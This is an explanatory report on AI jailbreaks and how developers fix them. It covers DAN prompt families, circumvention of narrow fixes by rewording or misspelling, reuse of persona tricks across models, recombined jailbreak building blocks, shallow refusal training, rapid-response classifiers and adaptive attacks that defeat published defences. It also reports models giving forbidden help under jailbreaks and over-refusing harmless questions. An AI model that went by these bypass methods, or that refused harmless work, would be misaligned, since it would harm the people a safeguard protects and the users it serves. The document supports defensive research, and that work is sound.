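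Shen and colleagues did not match each new version of a prompt to a particular block, so how closely these revisions followed OpenAI's blocks is partly guesswork. The best evidence of a link is that jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT updates with stronger protections. The extra length may not have helped, because longer prompts were only slightly more successful in their tests, and the difference could easily have been chance. Users were probably adding text without knowing which parts mattered.

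To measure how well the prompts worked, the team then took five from each of the 11 largest families and combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked every question five times, which made 107,250 samples, and used these to test six models. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5.

| Questions put to GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
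|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 categories | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |

The overall average understates the jailbreaks' effect because it includes subjects such as political lobbying and legal opinions, which GPT-3.5 usually discussed without a jailbreak. On questions about illegal activity, an average jailbreak raised the success rate about tenfold. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days, so people could look up a working jailbreak for most of 2023.

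### A fix that covered only the wording

OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts on each of them, as outsiders usually can't.

| GPT-3.5 version of 2023 | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June, so anyone who reported one of these prompts in the summer was reporting a fault that OpenAI had not fixed. In November, most of the prompts stopped working. Based on these figures alone, a developer might have declared the problem largely solved.

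But the November version also refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text and not to harm in the question. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard and tested it by rewording the prompts. Machine-translating them into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4%, having a language model rewrite them raised it to 37.6%, and misspelling 5% of the words raised it to 38.8%. With 10% of the words misspelt, the best prompt succeeded 85.7% of the time. On average, an attacker needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt.

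The fix was narrow, since the reported prompts failed but trivially altered versions worked. It still helped, because the average success rate after rewording stayed well below March's 68.5%, and attackers had to make an extra effort. It did less against prompts that few people had shared. Of 129 prompts from the smaller families, three still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording. OpenAI may never have seen them.

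### Copying from other models and public collections

A developer's fix protects only that developer's models. Within days of the launch of DeepSeek's earlier R1 model in early 2025, the security company Kela jailbroke it by telling it to play an evil confidant or a character with no restrictions. OpenAI had already blocked both tricks in ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* also reports that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, succeeded with three published techniques. One of them had worked an average of 65% of the time against eight other models the previous autumn. Kela then found that the persona tricks worked on Qwen 2.5-VL, a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

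Nobody needed to discover anything about R1 or Qwen to do this. The jailbreaks were already in public collections, though they might have looked new to DeepSeek because nobody could have reported them against a model that didn't exist yet. People had been sharing persona prompts since early 2023, and those written for ChatGPT often worked on other models. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the best of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, a Chinese model.

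Attackers can also copy techniques without copying prompts. FAR.AI tested this in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them from research papers, code repositories, forums and social media. Of these, 23 could carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a technical document. The others supported an attack by adding a persona, disguising the text or sending a follow-up message. The team rewrote the blocks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts.

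The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 more that an experienced red-teamer put together. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). If it succeeded on at least half the requests in a subject, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it succeeded on at least half again, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of those 72. This definition is fairly loose, since a jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks would count.

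| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost in practice. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that some of the successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find with about 15 minutes of searching.

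Many of the 385 combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 share the same blocks, so the counts don't measure how many separate faults a model has. A developer might stop a large group of these combinations with one good fix. Across models and subjects, the success rates of the expert's combinations closely tracked those of the random ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). Expertise seems to have made attacks on known weak points more effective without uncovering new ones.

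Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. People who checked 600 answers found that the automated graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the true totals may be higher. But the graders didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

The zeros also don't rule out occasional successes. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a success rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work better on well-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a separate universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood a large set of recombined public techniques that worked hundreds of times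 on competitors' models, so developers can defend against at least some public techniques. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at both companies.

### Faults that a new version brings back

A developer can reintroduce a known jailbreak by accident. A new model has different weights, so it may comply with a jailbreak prompt that the old model refused. Further training for another purpose can also weaken a model's refusals.

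To prove a regression, testers must show that a prompt worked, failed after a fix, and then worked again on a later version. Public evidence of this kind is scarce. The closest is FAR.AI's comparison of two Grok models, tested about two weeks apart. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many or more, and random search found more in total.

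An update can therefore strengthen one area while others stay weak or get weaker. But these totals don't show that any particular jailbreak was fixed and then came back. Some of the combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 may also have worked on Grok 4.3, and others may exploit new faults. Timm and colleagues also didn't know what the developer had tried to fix. They let Grok 4.5 write longer answers than Grok 4.3, but this probably made little difference, because fewer than 0.1% of answers may have been cut off under the shorter limit.

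Normally, only the developer has the records to tell whether a jailbreak is new or has returned. OpenAI reran its old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions. This is the right kind of test because the company knew the history of the prompts. A developer that doesn't keep its old jailbreaks may mistake a regression for a new discovery and build a second fix for the same fault.

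### Rediscovery, and what software flaws can tell us

Very little of this evidence can distinguish independent rediscovery from copying. In the tests on DeepSeek and in FAR.AI's study of combined techniques, the testers copied on purpose. In the DAN data, prompts within a family share so much wording that copying is by far the most likely explanation. But if two families use the same idea in different words, comparing their text can't show whether one author had read the other's prompts.

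Posting dates don't reliably show whether a jailbreak is a new discovery or a copy either. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Someone who saw only the Reddit post could have mistaken it for a new discovery. Similarly, the 277 jailbreak reports on GPT-5 that fell into six groups show that many testers found the same faults, but not whether they had shared their findings with each other.

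Researchers have measured rediscovery in ordinary software, where it can happen quickly. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 software flaws to find out how often this happens. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if at least two parties had reported it.

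The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

RAND, a US think tank, reached a lower figure in the same year, but it asked a different question. It studied flaws that a group had kept secret and measured how many of them other people found. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's slides on the study, defines this "collision rate" as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. The rate was 5.7% after one year and, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, below 1% after 90 days. CyberScoop puts it at 40% after 14 years, the longest period the data covered. If others had kept finding 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, the total would have been about 56%, so the flaws that survived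 longest may have been harder to find. Lawfare points out that the collection was small and may have been unusual.

The two rates don't contradict each other, because RAND studied flaws that a group had chosen to keep and use, while Herr and colleagues counted reports on popular products that many people were searching for faults. The rate also depends on how researchers count duplicates. An earlier version of *Taking Stock* gave higher rates for both browsers, partly because it relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates. Some of the reports labeled as duplicates were repeats from one person or came from Google's automatic testing software.

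A developer can't apply these percentages directly to jailbreaks. Two people can usually establish that they have found the same software flaw, but there is no such test for jailbreaks. Thousands of people have found the same fault if "the model misbehaves when it plays a character" counts as one, but almost nobody has rediscovered anything if each wording counts as a separate fault. Fixing a software flaw also normally ends further reports of it, which may be one reason why most rediscoveries came so early. A narrow fix to a jailbreak, however, leaves the fault open for others to find.

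On a weakly defended model, the true rate for jailbreaks is probably much higher than for software. About 6% of FAR.AI's random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. At that rate, someone who tried about 46 random combinations would have a 95% chance of finding one without copying it. They would probably not find the same combination as the last person, but they might well exploit the same weak point. None of the 1,000 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so two people who produce the same jailbreak for one of those models in the same week are more likely to have a common source.

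Developers could collect better evidence by asking everyone who reports a jailbreak where the idea came from and when they first got it to work. They would also need to compare reports with other developers, because a jailbreak that looks like a rediscovery to one company may have been known to another for months. Non-disclosure agreements can prevent such comparisons.

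## Choosing a fix that covers more than the reported prompt

A developer can often block a reported jailbreak prompt within hours, but blocking its variants is harder. OpenAI's changes to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 stopped most of the well-known prompts, yet many of them worked again with a few words misspelled. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a position paper that draws on the history of computer security, calls such fixes "bandaids" because they target one attack and may not stop many similar ones. To choose a broader fix, the developer needs some idea of why the jailbreak worked.

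### Two causes of failure in refusal training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that are still the usual starting point.

Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying instructions that look harmless. The "Do Anything Now" prompts did this by giving the model detailed directions for playing a character.

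Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, while its refusal training covers a much narrower range. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as a code, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing attacks around them. In one, they added style rules that made an ordinary refusal hard to write, and GPT-4 gave forbidden help with 25% of the harmful requests. When they reversed the rules to encourage refusal, GPT-4 gave no forbidden help. The conflict between the rules and refusing evidently mattered, not just the extra text.

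The clearest evidence of mismatched generalisation comes from comparing two models on encoded requests. GPT-4 gave forbidden help 34% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 3% of the time, mostly because it couldn't decode the requests. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to jailbreaks that fail on its predecessor, unless the developer extends its safeguards along with its abilities.

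Claude v1.3 shows the limits of a targeted fix. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried against it failed. But most of the 28 attacks they tried didn't use role play, and for each of their 32 harmful requests, at least one attack worked. Claude had learned to avoid a type of prompt, so it also refused a harmless question when it came inside a role-play prompt, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add 1 and 1.

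The two causes need different fixes. If a model fails because a request came in an unfamiliar form, the developer can train it on examples in many forms. This will probably help less when instructions conflict, because the model still has a strong tendency to do as it is told. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would solve neither problem. They also argued that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a classifier can't block an encoded request it can't decode. But they had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for both causes is indirect.

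### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a more specific weakness in two open models, Llama-2 and Gemma. When they gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama-2, 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then put a refusal phrase at the start of each answer from the version without refusal training, and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. That version had already learned that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

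Refusal training can therefore look successful when it has changed little more than the opening words. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that training lowers the probability that a model starts a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000, but leaves a 90% probability that it continues one already started. Ordinary tests will almost never produce a harmful answer, but an attacker who gets the model past its opening words will succeed nine times in ten. In experiments, the chat version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first 40.

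Standard training does little to prevent this. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then switch to a refusal mid-sentence. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it so rarely produces a harmful opening that training has almost no chance to penalise what follows.

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples that each began with part of a harmful answer and then switched unnaturally to a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests so that the model would keep its other abilities.

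| Type of attack on Llama-2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changing the settings by which the model picks words | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding text found by an automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The fix worked best against the attack that the training examples resembled, but it also helped against two others that the training hadn't included, so it was broader than blocking a prompt. The quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly. The fix was still far from complete, because an automated search succeeded almost one time in five.

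Models may also become less safe after later training partly because their refusals depend on the first few words of an answer. Training Llama-2 further on an ordinary task, summarising chats, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, though nobody had tried to weaken its refusals. When the training was limited in how far it could change the first few tokens of the model's answers, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well.

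### What later work has confirmed and revised

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes today's refusal training as still concentrated in the first few tokens. It proposes training the model to assess a conversation before it commits to an answer, so that refusal no longer depends on a stock opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps the usual order of answering but trains in stages. Across three models, this suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method did, and the effect lasted well into the answer.

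*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that several models that reason before they answer keep their tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lose it abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. A developer who strengthened only the opening of the answer might miss the weak point in these models.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even when a model is deep into a harmful answer, its internal calculations still contain a signal that the text is harmful, and the signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer. It is easiest to read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, so a safeguard can insert those tokens partway through an answer and check for the signal. This gives some grounds for optimism, because a model that continues with a harmful answer may well have detected the harm, and a fix can use that signal.

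Wei and colleagues' two causes have also held up. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by looking at which areas of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide evidence for one of the causes, mismatched generalisation. The theory is that a model that resists each technique alone may not have learned to resist them together. If that is right, testing a fix against one technique at a time will overstate what it covers.

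Evidence from AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, is mixed. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained systems to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and customer-management software. The systems copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to transfer to new ones. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (November 2026) found better transfer. Agents that had learned to stay within their authorisation still did so when the researchers reworded the permissions or split them between accounts, and they used wider permissions when they had them.

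These results may be compatible, because the November study changed the rule's wording and setting but kept the rule itself much the same, which is an easier test than a new task. Both studies examine how agents behave on their own, so they are only indirect evidence about users trying to break a safeguard.

### Five kinds of fix compared

A developer with a confirmed jailbreak has roughly five options.

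| Fix | Speed | Coverage | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Hours | Mostly attacks like those its writer had in mind | Very little | Attackers give the model instructions that compete with the rule |
| New or retrained classifier | Hours to weeks | Variants too, if its training examples are varied enough | Running a second model, and some over-refusal | Attackers find forms that it misjudges, and it goes out of date |
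| Further refusal training | Usually the slowest | Potentially every product that uses the model | Retraining and full retesting | The model learns surface features of the examples, or later training undoes the fix |
| Small trained add-on | About two hours of training in one small experiment | The kind of harm it was trained on | Slightly slower answers | Add-ons for different problems interfere with each other |
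| Steering of internal activations | Fairly quick once the developer has found the right internal pattern | Requests that produce that pattern | Possible damage to unrelated answers | Attackers avoid producing the pattern |

**A rule in the system prompt** is the easiest fix to add, but also the weakest. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used a one-line safety instruction as a baseline, which reduced toxic text only marginally and harmful answers modestly. A rule may still be worth adding while the developer prepares something better.

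Developers can change **a classifier** without altering the model, but it loses accuracy over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a classifier that learned from one month of labelled conversations and then got worse over the next nine months as jailbreaks changed. Retraining it every week on new human labels would have been expensive, so the paper proposes retraining it regularly on its own judgements. That is cheaper, but a classifier that misses a new kind of jailbreak will presumably also label it wrongly.

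**Further refusal training** changes the model itself, so it can help even where no classifier is running. But stronger refusals often come with more over-refusal. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several fixes on Llama-2. It measured the average success of four jailbreaks on harmful requests the fixes hadn't been trained on, and how often the model refused harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

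| Change to Llama-2 | Jailbreak success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| Training the model to unlearn harmful answers | 10.0% | 35.2% |
| SafeDecoding, which adjusts how the model picks each word | 1.5% | 80.8% |
| SafePatching, which merges one change that strengthens refusals with another that loosens them | 7.5% | 3.3% |

A developer looking only at jailbreak success would choose SafeDecoding and release a model that refused four out of five of these harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues designed SafePatching themselves, and Llama-2 is an old, small model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The result still suggests that the trade-off depends partly on the method, since SafePatching improved both measures.

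**A small trained add-on** works a little like a system prompt written in numbers instead of words. The developer trains a short sequence of values, equivalent to 50 tokens, and places it in front of every request, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In a test of toxic language on Llama-2, Arif and colleagues reduced toxicity by 69% with an add-on 0.003% of the model's size. A LoRA adapter, a more common add-on that inserts trained weights inside the model, reduced it by 73% but was about 200 times as large and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the smaller add-on.

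The add-on for toxicity cut the share of test prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with another add-on for gender bias brought the share back to 100%. The best compromise was to train one add-on on both problems in turn while repeating some of the earlier examples, and this still gave 58%. A developer therefore can't issue a separate add-on for every reported jailbreak and expect the benefits to accumulate. The method also requires a safer model to imitate, which a developer facing a new jailbreak may not have.

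**Steering internal activations** means changing the model's calculations as it runs, for example by strengthening the pattern associated with recognising harm. This requires access to the model's internals and can affect answers to unrelated prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) was built to measure that side effect. Attackers can also adapt to steering. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), an attack designed around one such defence succeeded 46.8% of the time in one setting by keeping an internal signal that the defence relied on below its threshold.

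### Rapid response, step by step

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and asked how much a developer could block after seeing only one example of each. Their method has five steps.

1. The developer identifies a jailbreak that worked. This may happen after the user has received the answer, because careful review is too slow to do during a conversation.
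2. A language model summarises the trick and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 of these for each type of jailbreak.
3. The developer trains a classifier on the generated jailbreaks, together with ordinary requests from real users.
4. The developer sets the classifier's threshold so that it blocks about as many requests as before. Otherwise it could appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything.
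5. The developer tests the classifier on new jailbreaks of the same type, on altered versions that it has never seen, and on harmless requests.

The altered versions in the last step make this a test of coverage. For example, if a jailbreak hid requests in one code, the altered version used a different code. The researchers tried six types of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o.

Retrained with one example of each type of jailbreak, the classifier cut the success rate by 99.6% on familiar jailbreaks and by 93.6% on altered versions. These reductions are relative to the original rate, so a jailbreak that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% of the time when altered. The altered version would succeed about 16 times as often as the familiar one, but much less often than before the fix.

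Peng and colleagues also gave the same generated examples to four other kinds of fix. Text-matching rules written by a language model did well on familiar jailbreaks, with more than a 15-fold reduction from a single example, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions, as one would expect of rules that depend on wording. The other three fixes all helped, but less than retraining did. They were a simpler classifier, a classifier that looked up similar known jailbreaks before judging, and protective text added to the user's prompt.

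Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the observed jailbreaks, the average success rate across familiar and altered attacks was 12%. With 1,000 generated variants of each type, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently. The protective text worked better than retraining when there were no variants, but hardly improved when there were many.

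The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The test may slightly understate the increase, because its harmless requests came from the same collection as those in the training data.

A larger limitation is that the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, rather than testing the new classifier against an attacker who had studied it and was trying to evade it. Rapid response, like later monitoring, also often acts after a user already has an answer, so it is best suited to misuse that takes many successful requests.

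### Rapid response in real products

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the method in its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards. The paper also shows that attackers can corrupt the classifier if they get misleading material into the update process.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a similar system in use, in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. They built the system for Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a classifier to protect other firms' AI models. Staff previously took 40 to 90 hours to update the classifier for a new threat and could handle only three or four a month. The new system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It became the main way of updating the product in April 2026, and over the next two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to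 take over.

The system needs more evidence than Peng and colleagues used. Sangfor's staff describe each new jailbreak technique and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. The system checks the conversations' labels and focuses training on the kinds of mistake the current classifier makes.

The harmless half addresses the problem seen in Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5. If people are disguising harmful requests in classical Chinese, the system also writes harmless requests in classical Chinese, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless examples are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. A developer using any kind of training to fix a jailbreak could do the same.

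Some of the 15 threats were plain-language requests about subjects the classifier had never covered, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. The classifier has only 1.7 billion parameters, so retraining it takes little compute. But Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the models they protect, which suggests that a classifier this small may be easier to fool than those models.

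### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers often test defences on a fixed set of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study each defence and adapt to it. They used automated attackers and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Reported attack success rates were originally near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

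| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

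A fixed test can be misleading. Attackers succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time with a standard set of old attacks and 96% of the time once they adapted. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without prompt-based defences. Human contestants together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search.

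These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked the classifiers they could see how confident each one was in its verdict, which the public normally can't. Nobody banned suspicious accounts or retrained the classifiers during the attacks, as a company might. Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly for jailbreaks, though both failed at least 96% of the time. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

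Nasr and colleagues still regard classifiers as a useful layer against unsophisticated attackers, who are probably the majority. They also point out that in image recognition, the training that gave real protection kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and the models defending against it together in this way.

The study does limit what the 93.6% reduction in the rapid-response experiment shows. Peng and colleagues measured how well one update covers close variants of a known jailbreak, which doesn't predict how the fix would do against a determined attacker. If the attacker adapts, the developer will need further updates, and the outcome then depends largely on whether finding a new variant takes longer than the day or so that a system like Sangfor's needs to respond.

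### Does a real fix take years or days?

Google and outside researchers disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google doesn't think jailbreak disclosure programmes are the right solution, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to a statement quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It asks users to report bad answers through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues claim rapid response can.

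The two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. Google has a good case if a fix means removing the reason the model can be persuaded. Competing objectives come from how developers train models, and nobody has eliminated the problem in the three years since Wei and colleagues described it. But the evidence favours FAR.AI if a fix only has to make a reported technique and its close variants much less likely to work. Sangfor makes such fixes in about a day, and even the purpose-built classifier that Anthropic added for Claude Fable 5 took less than three weeks.

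FAR.AI's tests of recombined public jailbreaks partly support both positions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood techniques that worked on Google's, so developers can do more about known techniques than Google had done. But FAR.AI credits their resistance to more than a year of work, which sounds much like the long-term effort Google described.

Even so, Google's argument is a weak reason not to accept jailbreak reports. Rapid response can't begin until someone supplies a first example, and a developer can use a reported jailbreak to train a classifier this week while starting on a repair that will take years.

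## How a safety fix can create a new weakness

Quick fixes and slow repairs can both give attackers an opening they didn't have before. When a new jailbreak appears soon after a fix, the developer needs to know whether the fix caused it, because withdrawing or redesigning the fix helps only if it did.

### Exposed, returned and created faults

Suppose a developer trains a model to resist role-play jailbreaks, and a week later users start getting forbidden help by spreading a request over several messages. The weakness may have existed already, and attackers turned to it when their easier method stopped working. It may be a regression, meaning an older weakness that was fixed and has returned. Or the role-play training may have created it. Running the new jailbreak on several versions of the system helps to show which of these happened.

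| Fault | Version just before the fix | Version with the fix | What else would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The jailbreak works | It works about as often | Nothing more |
| Returned | It fails | It works | It worked on an older version, before an earlier fix |
| Created | It fails, or works much less often | It works | It fails on a version that had similar retraining without the fix |

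A fault can be both returned and created, because retraining against one jailbreak may undo the fix for another.

The multi-message jailbreaks in this example would probably be an exposed fault. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied why defences built for single messages generally fail against longer conversations. They found that models often represented the harmful answers internally as benign, and did so more as the conversation went on. A defence that reacts to internal signs of harm would therefore have few signs to detect. If a developer adds such a defence and later sees more multi-message jailbreaks, the developer has failed to fix an old fault rather than created a new one.

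### Why the comparison needs a control

If the fix is a classifier or a rule in the system prompt, testers can switch it off, run the jailbreak again and compare the results. The comparison is harder if the fix involved retraining the model, because training is partly random and two models can differ even when the developer intended no difference.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness. They gave each of 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the 150 resulting models. Two models with the same base broke on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), but the most effective of 91 attack templates differed in a third of the pairs. When the base models came from separate training runs on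 the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811 and the most effective template differed in 73% of pairs.

A developer could therefore retrain a model, find that a different jailbreak now works best, and wrongly blame the fix. The models studied had at most one billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models, but a control model is still a sensible precaution. The developer can train one for the same number of steps on unrelated, harmless data. If a jailbreak succeeds 10% of the time before the fix, 30% with the fix and 28% on the control, the fix accounts for only about 2 points of the 20-point increase.

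Testers also need to attack each version from scratch, with equal effort. A prompt tuned against the new model may fail on the old one even if the old one is just as weak. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks found on one generation of Google's Gemma models drew harmful content from another generation only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. By contrast, *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 "with minimal adaptation", but gives no measured rate. That small adaptation may explain much of the difference, and a fair test has to allow for it.

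### Fixes that shift other risks

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic before-and-after evidence. It covers 32 models, each modified to reduce one of three risks (harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data), and measures how the other two risks changed. Of 166 comparisons, 128 showed a statistically significant change, and 83 of those were for the worse.

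Safety fixes did better than this total suggests. Among the 18 models the team modified itself, safety fixes improved other risks 17 times and worsened them 9 times. Bias fixes improved other risks 8 times and worsened them 22 times. A developer worried about jailbreaks therefore has reason to also check the effects of fixes for other problems, such as bias.

For four cases in which a risk had risen, Meng and colleagues trained a control model on school maths problems.

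| Fix | Model | Risk that rose | Change with the fix | Change with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, for privacy | Llama-3.2-1B | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Task Vector, for bias | Gemma-2-2B | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |
| Unbias, for bias | Llama-3.2-1B | Misjudging privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Unbias, for bias | Llama-3.1-8B | Misjudging privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |

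These are relative changes, so an increase of 35.2% would raise a rate of 20% to about 27%. In two of the cases, ordinary training also raised the risk, but only about a third as much as the fix did.

The controls make this strong evidence that a fix can do damage in small models (all 32 had between 1 and 13 billion parameters). The team repeated its measurements with different random samples of answers but didn't repeat the training runs, so the results don't capture the randomness that Chang and colleagues found. The team measured compliance only with plain harmful requests, so the results don't show how the models would have handled jailbreaks.

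Testing a model with direct requests can miss damage caused by a safety fix. After one fix, a Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information just as before, but an attack designed to extract email addresses succeeded 60.1% more often.

This seems to happen partly because some of a model's internal units affect several risks at once. When Meng and colleagues reset such units to their original activity, the unwanted increase shrank. Freezing them during training offset at least 35% of the increase in each of five cases, and the fixes still met their original goals.

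### Unequal treatment as a lever

Safety training may also leave a model more willing to help some groups of people than others. An attacker can then make a jailbreak more likely to work by claiming to belong to one of the favored groups.

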